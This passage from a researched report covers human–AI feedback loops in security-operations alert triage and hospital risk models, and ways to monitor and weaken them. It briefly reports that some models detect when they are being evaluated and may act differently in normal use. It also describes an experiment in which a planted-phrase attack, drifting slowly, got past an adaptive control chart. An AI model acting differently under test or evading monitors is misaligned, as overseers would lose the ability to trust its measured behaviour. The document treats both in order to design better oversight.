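*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports more reassuring results. In the study, 21 students sorted tweets by whether they supported, opposed, merely mentioned or had nothing to do with government measures against the pandemic. One group worked without help. Another saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. A third saw suggestions from the same model, but the researchers kept retraining it on each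 student's own answers, which created a small feedback loop.

The share of suggestions that students accepted barely changed between rounds, though it should have risen if they had come to trust the suggestions too much. With fixed suggestions, the acceptance rate was 73% in the first round and 72% in the second. In the retrained group it was 68% and then 69%. Students also made many sensible corrections, such as changing 99 of the fixed model's suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated".

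The suggestions made the labels more accurate. On 60 control tweets with expert answers, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those given fixed suggestions and 83% for those given retrained ones. But the fixed suggestions matched the expert answers on 97% of these tweets and the retrained ones on 94%, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than their group did. Because so few suggestions were wrong, the control tweets provide little evidence of how students respond to an error.

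A stable acceptance rate has the same limitation. The fixed model was right on about 68% of test tweets, close to the rate at which students accepted its suggestions. The students may have judged the suggestions correctly, or they may have accepted some wrong ones and rejected some right ones. If an agent in a SOC were right on more than 99% of alerts, analysts who approved everything would have almost the same acceptance rate as analysts who checked everything.

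Students differed widely, particularly in the retrained group. One student in that group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion, while all the others took at least seven seconds. Beck and colleagues removed that student's answers from the data. A ticket archive keeps such answers unless somebody builds a way to filter them out, and an analyst who approves cases that quickly also adds more of them to the archive than slower colleagues do.

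### What agreement can hide

Given these findings, the two figures in Elastic's rise from 60% to 92% may not measure quite the same thing. When the figure was 60%, analysts had largely stopped reading the AI's summaries, so they reached most of their verdicts without the AI. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the summaries and often approving them.

Let a be the share of cases in which an analyst working alone would agree with the AI, and d the share of disagreements in which the analyst gives way after seeing its verdict. Then

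measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × d.

If d were 33%, as in the faces experiment, agreement would rise from 60% to 73% just because analysts had started reading the verdicts. A measured 92% would correspond to 88% agreement between independent judgements. Most of Elastic's improvement would still be real, which is plausible given how much useful context the company added. For the whole rise to occur without any improvement in the AI, analysts would have to give way in 80% of disagreements.

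The effect on the record could be more serious than on the headline figure. In the monthly example, the record recovered when analysts found two missed attacks a month but only held steady when they found one. Analysts who would find two on their own, but defer to the system a third of the time, find about 1.3. The record would then recover much more slowly, and a few unlucky months could cancel the improvement.

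### Evidence from working SOCs

There is little direct evidence about how analysts respond to wrong verdicts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026, about their experience with language models. They valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more, their main worry shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied too much on the models. They still felt competitive pressure to adopt the tools.

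Interviews record what practitioners fear but cannot measure how often they approve a wrong verdict. The researchers also asked every participant to assess five listed risks, including over-reliance, so its prominence may come partly from the questions. Still, the participants included managers and engineers as well as analysts, and all had hands-on experience with language models.

Usage records suggest that many analysts still make the decision themselves. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and wording their messages. At Elastic, by contrast, analysts approve a verdict that arrives with every alert.

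Written summaries can also add errors to the history. Banstola and colleagues cite another study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced inaccuracies. Summaries that people and the model wrote together could be clearer and more consistent. If an analyst approves a faulty summary in one click, later agents may read it as background to the next case.

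Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated one form of misplaced trust, in which analysts rely too heavily on a raw confidence score. They assumed that these analysts would escalate an alert only at 70% or above, instead of 50%, and the number of missed attacks rose. No analysts took part, so the result does not show whether analysts behave this way. Chowdhury and Tanvir say there is little empirical work on how such scores affect escalation.

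*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) likewise notes that evaluations focus on how well the tools perform and leave open how they change analysts' decisions. None of these SOC studies compared analysts who saw known attacks labeled "harmless" with analysts who saw the same attacks without a verdict. It is therefore unknown how often human approval causes an agent's missed attacks to be recorded as harmless.

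## Monitoring that would catch the drift

A SOC has to measure for itself how often its agent's missed attacks are recorded as harmless. Most dashboards can't show this, because they compare the model with labels it helped produce. Monitoring needs labels from another source, and enough of them to tell a real change from chance.

### Why the usual figures stay good

The AUC (area under the curve), a common metric for classifiers, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a triage model escalates any alert that scores above 0.4. It gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and two harmless alerts 0.2 and 0.1, so it catches all three attacks. If retraining halves every score, the AUC is still perfect because the order stays the same, but the model catches only one attack.

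In the intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues, the AUC stayed stable while false predictions of death increased. They therefore recommend the false-positive rate as a better warning sign, but it works only with clean labels. For a triage agent, the equivalent is the share of real attacks it closes, also measured on independent labels.

A stable AUC is therefore no evidence against a feedback loop. A falling AUC is still worth investigating, because AUC fell in some of the runs with yearly retraining.

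Hospitals often test a model before release in a silent trial, running it on live cases without showing anyone its predictions. Adam and colleagues (2022) point out that such a trial can't capture error amplification, because hidden predictions don't affect any labels.

Adam and colleagues propose comparing, before and after release, the share of recorded positives that the model predicted. A sudden rise suggests that the labels have started to follow the predictions. A silent trial can still supply the "before" figure. In the hospital's silent trial, people label every backup-account alert, and the model catches four of ten attacks. A year after release, the archive contains four attacks, and the model caught all of them. The recorded catch rate has risen from 40% to 100%, although the model hasn't changed. With so few attacks, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the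 time, so the hospital would need to pool data from several rules.

In the simulations, this comparison needed between 20 and 440 new cases to detect the loop. By then, the false-positive rate of one model that began with only 100 training cases had risen from 5% to 25%.

### Falling escalations and rising agreement

A fall in escalations, which managers often welcome, can mean that there were fewer attacks or that the agent is missing some. Suppose an agent escalates 60 alerts in January, ten of them attacks, and 30 in June, five of them attacks. There may have been only five attacks in June, or there may have been ten and the agent closed the alerts for the other five. In both cases, one escalation in six is an attack and the archive lists no missed attacks.

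Agreement with analysts, such as Elastic's 92%, is just as ambiguous, because it rises both when the agent improves and when analysts stop checking.

This is a general problem in AI monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST. It lists the lack of reliable labels after release as a barrier, and performance baselines, alarm thresholds and human–AI feedback loops as gaps. How often to check a system is still an open question.

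### What a monitor should estimate

When a model's predictions change outcomes, its raw accuracy no longer measures how good those predictions are. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk with a follow-up visit that prevents the return, high-risk predictions come true less often and low-risk predictions come true more often, even if the model is unchanged.

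The paper's answer is to estimate how often the predictions would be right if every patient received a given treatment:

Pr(Y(a) = v | the model predicts v under treatment a),

where Y(a) is the outcome under treatment a and v is either "returns" or "does not return". Nobody observes both outcomes for one patient. The monitor therefore divides by the probability of the treatment each patient received, much as the correction for uneven patrols divides by the share of visits.

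Feng and colleagues compared three things a monitor could check:

| Check | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of warnings and reassurances | Easy to interpret | Can hide a decline in one group |
| The same figures within chosen groups | Finds a decline in a listed group | Needs more data, and the choice of groups matters |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Fastest in the simulations | Harder to interpret, and can react to a small group the model never predicted well |

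They tried each check on data where doctors chose treatments freely and on data where the treatment was partly random. They compared the resulting six procedures with a naive one that ignored the model's influence. In 12 simulated settings, patients' risks changed suddenly after the 500th patient.

The naive monitor was the fastest to detect a change in risk that affected everyone, partly because the accuracy of warnings had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the corrected methods. Random treatment helped only sometimes, mainly when the change affected patients on the treatment doctors seldom chose.

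Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions, without randomising treatment, is a reasonable choice for the readmission model. That choice doesn't carry over to alert triage, because a hospital eventually sees whether each patient returns, while a SOC learns nothing about a closed alert unless someone investigates it. Alert triage is closer to the paper's example of verification bias, in which a diagnostic test affects who gets the biopsy that would confirm the diagnosis. As with patrols, weighting works only if every kind of alert has some chance of investigation.

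Trust in the model makes monitoring harder. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) simulated doctors with low, medium and high trust. Higher trust generally delayed detection because doctors treated more of the high-risk patients, which left fewer untreated outcomes to check the predictions against. At the highest level of trust, a monitor that used probability weights never detected the change, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities.

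Retraining can also delay an alarm. In the same simulations, a model that updated itself adjusted quickly enough to a small change to postpone the alarm, but too slowly to a large change to delay it much. The delay is harmless only if the new labels are right.

### Six sources of independent evidence

The tests below avoid the model's own labels in different ways, and each has a different blind spot.

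| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | Analysts' time and a random sample of closed alerts | Missed attacks of any type that investigation can reveal | Attacks that left no evidence, and rare errors if the sample is small |
| Seeded test | Simulated attacks and a confidential list of them | A change in the miss rate for the simulated types | Types that nobody thought to simulate |
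| Fixed reference set | Old alerts with independent labels, kept out of training | A change in the model or in the history it reads | New software and new attack methods |
| Frozen earlier model | An archived copy and extra computing power | Verdicts that have moved away from the earlier version's | Errors that both versions make |
| Cases without AI | Analysts who handle a random share unaided | The joint effect of the model and its influence on reviewers | Small effects |
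| Outside incidents | Reports from police, partners, customers or the attackers | Attacks that every internal check missed | Thefts that nobody notices |

### Blind audits of closed alerts

For a blind audit, a program picks closed alerts at random and removes the agent's verdict, confidence score and summary. It mixes in some escalated alerts so that auditors can't infer the verdict from knowing that every case was closed. The auditor searches the logs, contacts people where necessary and records a label before anyone compares it with the agent's.

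If a fraction p of closed alerts are missed attacks, the chance that n random audits include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one in 1,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, auditing 3,000 closures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, the audits take 500 hours. If the auditors find none, the SOC can be 95% confident that the rate of missed attacks is no higher than about one in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on that rate after n audits with no missed attacks is roughly 3/n.

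Finding one missed attack is easier than measuring the rate of missed attacks. If one audit in 1,000 finds a missed attack, 3,000 audits will find three on average, but a count of three is compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Detecting a rise from one to two per 1,000 with 80% probability takes between 8,000 and 9,000 audits.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless alert in 200 as an attack, 3,000 audits will produce about 15 false discoveries alongside the three real ones. A second person who hasn't seen the first label should therefore check every apparent missed attack.

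Published guidance for SOCs recommends reviewing a sample of the AI's decisions but not hiding those decisions from reviewers. *AI Decision Review Guidelines* advises daily spot checks of a small random sample of alerts that AI closed or escalated, a weekly review by theme and a detailed review after incidents. Analysts record on a form whether the AI's decision was correct, so they see that decision before they judge the alert. If reviewers accept a third of the wrong verdicts they see, they will find two of every three missed attacks in the sample, and 3,000 reviews will give an 86% chance of finding at least one. The guidance also recommends tracking the reversal rate, the share of automatic closures that people later overturn, which is as ambiguous as the agreement figure.

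In medicine, Adam and colleagues recommend recording a doctor's opinion before and immediately after the doctor sees a model's prediction. The difference measures the model's influence. They consider this practical only for a random sample of patients. In a security operations centre, the same record would show how often analysts abandon a correct judgement after seeing the model's output.

Blinding doesn't add facts missing from the logs, so auditors of the backup-account alert also need time to phone the administrator.

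### Weighting an uneven sample

Purely random audits spend most of their time on dull alerts. A stratified sample divides the closures into groups and examines a larger share of the riskier ones. The total then needs weights:

estimated missed attacks = sum over groups of (closures in the group × missed attacks found ÷ audits in the group).

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month. Of these, 1,000 involve valid passwords used from unfamiliar computers and 9,000 are routine. The SOC audits 500 from each group.

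| Group | Closures | Audits | Missed attacks found | Each audit stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar computers | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 2 alerts | 20 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 500 | 1 | 18 alerts | 18 |

The estimate is 38 missed attacks, or 0.38% of closures. Without weights, 11 missed attacks in 1,000 audits would give an estimate of 1.1%, almost three times as high.

Nearly half of the estimate comes from the single discovery among the routine alerts, so that part is very uncertain. Audits should still include routine alerts, because the agent's most confident errors are likely to be among them.

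### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the miss rate with far fewer cases, because every case is an attack. With the administrator's permission, a tester at the hospital could sign in as the backup account from a computer the account has never used. The resulting alert would enter the normal queue, and the tester would note whether the agent escalates it.

The standard formula for the number of tests is

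n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the acceptable miss rate and p₁ the rate the SOC wants to detect. The constants correspond to a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 150. Because misses come in whole numbers, the actual rule would be to act if the agent misses 13 or more. That gives a false-alarm chance of about 4% and slightly lower power, about 75%.

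Once the SOC has the verdict on a seeded case, it must remove the case from the training data, the ticket history and the attack statistics. Otherwise a few months of seeded cases could easily outnumber the real attacks in the archive.

An agent may also recognise the tests. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in normal use. To check for this, testers can add harmless cases staged in the same way as the tests. If the agent escalates these much more often than ordinary harmless alerts, something in the staging is probably revealing the tests.

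Seeds and audits can check each other. If an agent misses a fraction m of attacks and catches C of them, it should have missed

C × m ÷ (1 − m).

If 90 attacks were caught in a month, a seeded miss rate of 10% implies that ten were missed. The stratified audit above estimated 38, which would mean a real miss rate of about 30% (38 of 128). This gap suggests that real attackers are harder to recognise than simulated ones, although the audit estimate is uncertain.

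### Reference sets and frozen models

A reference set is a fixed collection of alerts that people labeled independently of the agent. Engineers test every new version of the agent on it but never train the agent on it. Because the alerts stay the same, any change in the score must come from a change in the agent or from randomness in its answers.

Comparing two versions case by case makes this test more sensitive. Suppose the set contains 500 attacks, of which the old version misses 40 and the new one misses 49. If these counts came from two separate samples, chance could easily explain the difference. But on the same 500 cases, the new version misses 12 attacks that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, at least 12 of these 15 changes would be new misses only about 2% of the time.

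The set can also test for drift caused by the ticket history alone. Engineers run the same agent on the set twice, once with the ticket history from when they built it and once with today's history. If the agent closes more of the real attack alerts the second time, the newer tickets are changing its verdicts, even without retraining.

A reference set becomes less representative as software and attacks change. An old set would not have revealed the fall in accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured after their company installed new software. Adding a dated batch every few months while still using the old ones keeps the test relevant and the scores comparable.

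Engineers keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, including its instructions and stored history. They run it on every new alert, with its outputs hidden, and compare it with the current model. A month with few real attacks affects both versions, so the comparison partly controls for changes in the outside world.

Suppose the frozen version would escalate 500 of 10,000 alerts and the live version escalates 300, including 50 that the frozen version would close. The live version then closes 250 alerts that the frozen version would escalate. Auditing those 250 takes much less work than 3,000 random audits, but it can't replace them, because both versions may close many of the same attacks.

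The frozen model may be out of date, so disagreement with it identifies alerts worth auditing but doesn't show which version is right.

### Cases handled without AI

None of the tests so far measures the agent's full effect on the record, because some of that effect passes through analysts. A SOC can measure the full effect by sending a random share of alerts to people who see no AI verdict, no AI summary and no past closures that came from the AI. If they find more attacks per 1,000 alerts than the normal process does, the normal process is missing some.

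Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, developed a stricter version for cases where a prediction may change the outcome. They assign predictions at random, half positive and half negative, and test whether outcomes differ between the two groups. For a 5% significance level, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

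where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups. For the hospital's backup-account alerts, compare a true attack rate of 1% with the 0.4% that the AI process records. N is then about 1,480. At that size the test succeeds only about half the time, so 80% power needs roughly twice as many.

The formula requires very large samples when the two rates are close. In the simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to detect a very small difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such settings "regions of indistinguishability". They also assume that the effect is the same for all cases. An agent that misses only attacks that use stolen passwords would violate that assumption, and averaging over all alerts could hide the problem.

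Showing analysts random verdicts would be reckless in a SOC, since it would label some real attacks "harmless". Withholding the verdict is safer, and it needs fewer extra cases because the normal process already supplies a large comparison group. About 1,000 unaided alerts give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.4% rate in a one-sided test. The hospital gets only 1,000 backup-account alerts a year, so it would have to combine alerts from many rules.

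Adam and colleagues object that randomisation would not be acceptable in a clinic, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. The objection is weaker for alerts that go to a person instead of a program. The main drawback there is that randomisation takes up analysts' time.

### Incidents reported from outside

Police, a partner organisation or a ransom demand may reveal an attack that the SOC missed. For each confirmed incident, investigators should list every alert the attack triggered and what the agent did with each one.

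Suppose outside reports reveal eight intrusions in a year, and the SOC had already caught five. That implies a catch rate of 63%, but with only eight cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. Noisy attacks are also more likely to come to light, so the catch rate for quiet ones is probably lower. These reports are most useful as examples, because a single closed alert from a confirmed intrusion can show analysts what to look for in the rest of the archive.

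They can also arrive months late. Fybish and Susnjak note that a feedback loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Adding up small deviations

Weekly results can be slightly bad many times in a row without any one of them looking alarming. A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it crosses a limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations, so a run of small ones can trigger a signal. Feng and colleagues used versions of it in both of their papers.

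Suppose a SOC seeds 40 attacks a week and expects the agent to miss two, or 5%. It wants to know if the rate doubles to four. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + misses − 3).

The 3 lies between the acceptable rate of two misses a week and the bad rate of four, so the total tends to stay near zero at two and to grow at four. The SOC acts when the total reaches 5.

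| Week | Attacks missed (of 40) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 (act) |

A simpler rule would raise an alarm only if a single week had seven or more misses, and it would not have raised one here. At the acceptable miss rate, the simpler rule gives a false alarm about once in 295 weeks and the CUSUM about once in 237. When the miss rate doubles, the simpler rule takes ten weeks on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM about five.

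The choice of baseline for the chart is critical. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that answered one another's questions and stored the replies. The answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart summarised the whole group's behaviour. It gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its limits were fixed during an early period, but few alarms when they were based on the latest 200 steps.

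The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of real answers, up to 75% of the time. When the agent changed over ten steps, the adaptive chart gave a clear alarm. When it changed over 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with it and the chart gave little warning. The other agents' accuracy ended up lower after this slow attack than after the sudden one.

Helm and colleagues prove that a chart of this kind has extra power to detect a lasting shift only until its window contains only shifted data. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent results. They conjecture that no monitor can detect every slow attack without also flagging legitimate learning.

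A feedback loop can cause drift as slowly as an attacker can. If an agent's miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, each week's result is only 1.1 points above the average of the previous ten weeks, even though the rate rises by more than ten points in a year. A chart that compares the miss rate with a fixed target of 5% would show the whole rise. Legitimate learning shouldn't set off the chart, because it measures errors against known answers rather than changes in behaviour. Helm and colleagues did not test such a chart.

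An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. Feng and colleagues applied their 2024 method to a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using 2,434 patient records. The chart signalled a change in late 2020. Possible causes included new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of Covid-19 itself. In a SOC, the frozen model and the reference set help separate changes in the agent from changes in its environment.

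### A schedule for a triage agent

No standard sets how often to run these checks or what level should trigger action. The values below suit a hypothetical security operations center (SOC) where an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, misses 5% of seeded attacks when it starts work, and misses no more than one attack per 1,000 alerts it closes.

| When | Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
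| Daily | 25 blind audits of closed alerts | One confirmed missed attack | Re-examine similar closures and correct their labels |
| Every 120 days | Total from those 3,000 audits, weighted if the sample was uneven | Seven missed attacks | Stop automatic closure for the alert types involved |
| Weekly | 40 seeded attacks, plotted on a CUSUM | Running total of 5 | Pause retraining and send those alert types to analysts |
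| Weekly | Frozen model on the same alerts | The live agent closes at least one percentage point more | Blind-audit 100 of the alerts that only the live agent closed |
| Before each update | Reference set, compared case by case | Significantly more attacks lost than gained, such as 12 against three | Keep the old version |
| Every 90 days | 20 alerts a day handled without AI | 13 attacks where the AI process's rate predicts seven | Treat recent labels as unreliable and look for the cause |
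| On each outside report | Trace every alert from the incident | One closed alert | Same as for a failed audit |

If the true rate is one missed attack per 1,000 closures, the audits will find seven or more in 3,000 only about 3% of the time. If the rate is three per 1,000, they will do so about 79% of the time. At ten minutes each, the audits and the unaided alerts take about seven and a half hours a day, roughly one full-time post, seven days a week. A smaller SOC could run the same checks over longer periods but would detect problems later.

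Pausing retraining stops new labels from adding to the problem, but it doesn't repair the model. If a SOC's agent reads past tickets, the SOC also has to keep the suspect closures out of the tickets the agent can look up.

### A schedule for an overtime allocator

To monitor an agent that assigns investigation shifts, the hospital needs to know what investigators find in places the agent would not have chosen. The basic tool is a lottery shift, which goes to a random unit regardless of what the agent recommends. Suppose the hospital's crisis has grown, and the agent now assigns 20 extra shifts a night between the clinics and the laboratories. The hospital reserves four of the 20 for the lottery, two for each unit, and picks the investigators for them at random.

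After 30 nights, each unit has had 60 lottery shifts. At a find rate of about 10%, these shifts should find a total of around 12 incidents. Because both units had the same number of visits, the split of finds should follow their true incident rates. If the clinics receive 20% of the agent's shifts and should not receive more, they should account for about 20% of the lottery finds. There would then be only a 2% chance that six or more of the 12 came from the clinics.

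| When | Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | Whether the four lottery shifts took place | Two nights without them | A named manager must approve any further cancellation |
| Weekly | Each unit's share of the agent's 16 shifts, compared with its share at the start of the crisis | Less than half the starting share | Prevent further cuts until the 30-night check |
| Weekly | Weight of reports that staff made with no investigator present | Under 10% of the agent's record | Phone the units that report least |
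| Every 30 nights | Finds from lottery shifts only | Six of 12 from a unit that gets 20% of the shifts | Return to an even split while someone investigates |
| Every 30 nights | 20 harmless simulated faults in each unit | Staff in one unit report 12 and in the other only four | Stop treating report counts as comparable |
| On each outside report | Hours the affected unit had received | An incident in a unit whose hours the agent had cut | Review that cut and similar ones |

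The simulated faults test for unequal reporting, which the lottery can't correct. If staff in both units were equally likely to report a fault, the clinics would account for four or fewer of the 16 reports only about 1% of the time.

The schedule leaves out total finds per shift because a runaway loop can improve that number. A crisis that lasts three weeks ends before the 30-night check, so the hospital should keep the lottery results and use them to set the starting split in the next crisis.

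## Design changes that weaken the loop

Monitoring finds wrong labels after they have entered the record. Engineers can also keep some wrong labels out, or limit their influence on later verdicts, by changing how the system closes alerts, stores results and updates the model. Each change takes analyst time, lets some attacks through or slows adaptation to new software.

### Choosing a threshold for the long run

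Engineers usually set a classifier's threshold to get the best results at release. This can be a poor choice if the model's errors will return as labels. In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues propose simulating the later updates first and choosing the threshold τ with the best average result:

long-run score(τ) = [s₁(τ) + s₂(τ) + … + s_T(τ)] ÷ T,

where sᵢ(τ) is the model's performance after the i-th simulated update. Engineers first rule out any threshold that would make the model too weak to be useful at release. If they have too little data for the simulation, they take the remaining threshold that produces the fewest label-corrupting errors.

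Adam and colleagues tested this shortcut on the intensive-care records. The model wrongly predicted death for 19% of survivors at the threshold with the best initial F1 score, and for 9% at the alternative threshold. After 2002, the models with the lower false-positive rate performed better on average. With the larger of two networks, they also ended with a better F1 score, even though the other models' thresholds were reset at every update to maximize F1.

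In alert triage, missed attacks corrupt the labels, so the equivalent change is to escalate at a lower score. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 20 attacks. At one threshold the model escalates 100 alerts and misses eight attacks, and at a lower one it escalates 400 and misses three. The lower threshold requires 300 more investigations, or 50 hours at ten minutes each, but it catches five more attacks and prevents five wrong labels. If a language-model agent has no reliable score, engineers can require more evidence before it closes an alert, as AIDA's separate judge does.

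### Handing uncertain alerts to people

In "learning to defer", a second model decides which cases a person should handle. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres*, describe a version called L2DHF that keeps learning from analysts' answers:

1. A group of four classifiers gives each alert a priority from "normal" to "critical".
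2. The system searches a store of alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds a match, the analyst's priority replaces the classifiers'.
3. For every other alert, a deferral agent compares the alert with that store and either accepts the priority or sends the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority, and the answer enters the store.
5. The deferral agent receives a score for its choice and adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning.

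The test simulated 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. It used two public collections of network attacks. The comparison system followed a fixed rule of deferring an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| | Classifiers alone | Fixed rule | L2DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical alerts correct, UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
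| Critical alerts correct, CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Critical alerts that the deferral stage processed, CICIDS2017 | none | 81% | 63% |

The 100% figure covers only the alerts that L2DHF had time to process, which were 10% of all alerts in CICIDS2017. If the remaining critical alerts kept the classifiers' 62.4% accuracy, about 86% of all critical alerts had the right priority, which is still much better than either alternative. As the agent learned, deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour on UNSW-NB15 but stayed at about 13 on CICIDS2017.

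The scoring rule tolerates some dangerous closures. Deferring a critical alert with the wrong priority earns 9 points, deferring an alert with the right priority costs 5, and accepting a priority always earns 0. If an alert marked "normal" has a probability p of being critical and is otherwise harmless, the expected score for deferring it is

9p − 5(1 − p) = 14p − 5,

which is positive only when p exceeds 36%. An agent that considered only the immediate score would accept "normal" for an alert with a one-in-three chance of being a critical attack. Engineers can change these values, at the price of more deferrals.

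The zero score for acceptance also means that the agent learns nothing from the alerts it accepts. Random choices partly solve this. Under the published formula, the agent chooses at random 75% of the time at first and about 7% after 12 weeks. A SOC that switched off these random choices to save time would lose its only evidence about the alerts the agent is confident in accepting.

Jalalvand and colleagues suggest that leaving "normal" alerts out of the deferral stage would free time for severe ones. This would be risky if the system used the classifiers' own labels to decide which alerts to leave out. In one comparison on CICIDS2017, the classifiers mislabeled 21 critical alerts, all as "normal".

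The simulated analyst was never wrong, and the researchers did not retrain the classifiers during the test. The results therefore don't show how L2DHF behaves in a feedback loop. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's mistaken answer would stay in the store with no way to revise it. It would then override the classifiers in step 2, even when they were right. They suggest having several analysts check an answer before it becomes permanent, or auditing the store regularly, both of which take more analyst time.

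### Recording where each label came from

A ticket that lists only "harmless" and an analyst's name doesn't show whether the analyst investigated the alert or clicked to approve the AI's verdict. The ticket should also record which version of the agent gave a verdict, whether the analyst saw it first and what new evidence the analyst found. Engineers can then treat the labels differently:

| How the label arose | Use in training | Use in the history that agents read |
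|---|---|---|
| An analyst decided without seeing the AI's verdict | Full weight | Show as a human finding |
| An analyst saw the verdict and checked it against new evidence, such as a call to the administrator | Full weight if the evidence settles the case | Show with the evidence |
| An analyst approved the verdict without new evidence | Low weight | Show as the AI's verdict |
| The AI closed the alert alone | Low weight or none | Hide, or mark as unchecked |

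The effect of weighting can be estimated with the earlier SOC example, in which 10% of labels are independent and each new model under-reports attacks by one percentage point relative to its training data. The last column shows how many equally weighted labels would give about the same statistical precision.

| Weight of each model-written label | Long-run deviation | Equivalent number of labels, per 1,000 |
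|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 points | 756 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 points | 331 |
| 0 | 1 point | 100 |

A weight of 0.1 removes most of the accumulated bias but also about two thirds of the statistical information. With less information, the one-point error would probably grow, so the real gain would be smaller.

Excluding the AI's closures altogether makes attacks look more common than they are, as happened with AACT. Engineers can correct this with the weighting from the urn correction. If people examine every escalated alert and a random 5% of closed ones, each label from a closed alert counts 20 times.

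Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose a stricter separation for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). They set aside a group of people whose treatment the score does not guide, and update the model only on data from that group. A larger group gives a better model but leaves more people without a score to guide their treatment. The paper proves that with a well-chosen group size, the total cost for N people grows as N^(2/3), so eight times as many people would mean about four times the cost. Alerts that a SOC sends to analysts without an AI verdict could serve the same purpose and also help with monitoring.

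### Storing facts separately from conclusions

An agent's memory similarly needs to separate what happened from what the agent concluded from it. Wang and colleagues tested a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores past actions and their outcomes but no general rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar past records directly or uses them to derive advice that it discards afterwards.

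Llama-4-Scout solved 30.6% of unseen science tasks with this design, and 20.0% when the agent stored only past actions. The design beat the other three memory designs in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-4-31B on science tasks, where storing both actions and rules did slightly better (56.3% against 54.1%). Deriving advice can require an extra model call, but this design still used the fewest calls on average of those tested.

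In a SOC, such an agent would store "the backup account signed in from a new computer, and nobody contacted the administrator" but not "these sign-ins are routine". The protection is incomplete because bad advice can still return through the records of the actions it influenced.

### What helped and what failed at the update

Adam and colleagues also compared ways to keep a model from learning its own errors. In the intensive-care simulations, those errors were false predictions of death.

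| Change | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use a simpler model | When the model initially misjudged 20% of survivors, logistic regression deteriorated much less than a network with four hidden layers. At 10%, size made no clear difference | With correct labels and enough data, the large network was better |
| Restrain a large network with dropout or weight decay, two standard training methods | Both greatly reduced the deterioration | Engineers must tune the strength |
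| Discard every case the model predicted as positive | The most effective method | Also discards the correct predictions |
| Discard only positive predictions with low confidence | Helped less | Keeps the confident errors |
| Reweight cases by how well they agree with a clean set of labels | Second best on intensive-care data | Takes much more computing and slows learning when the labels are sound |
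| Adjust the training for a known error rate | Helped on both datasets tested, but less on income data | Someone has to know the error rate |
| Estimate each case's effect on the model and discard the harmful ones | Two versions, leave-one-out and Data Shapley, found few of the corrupted labels | Too slow to run on the intensive-care data |

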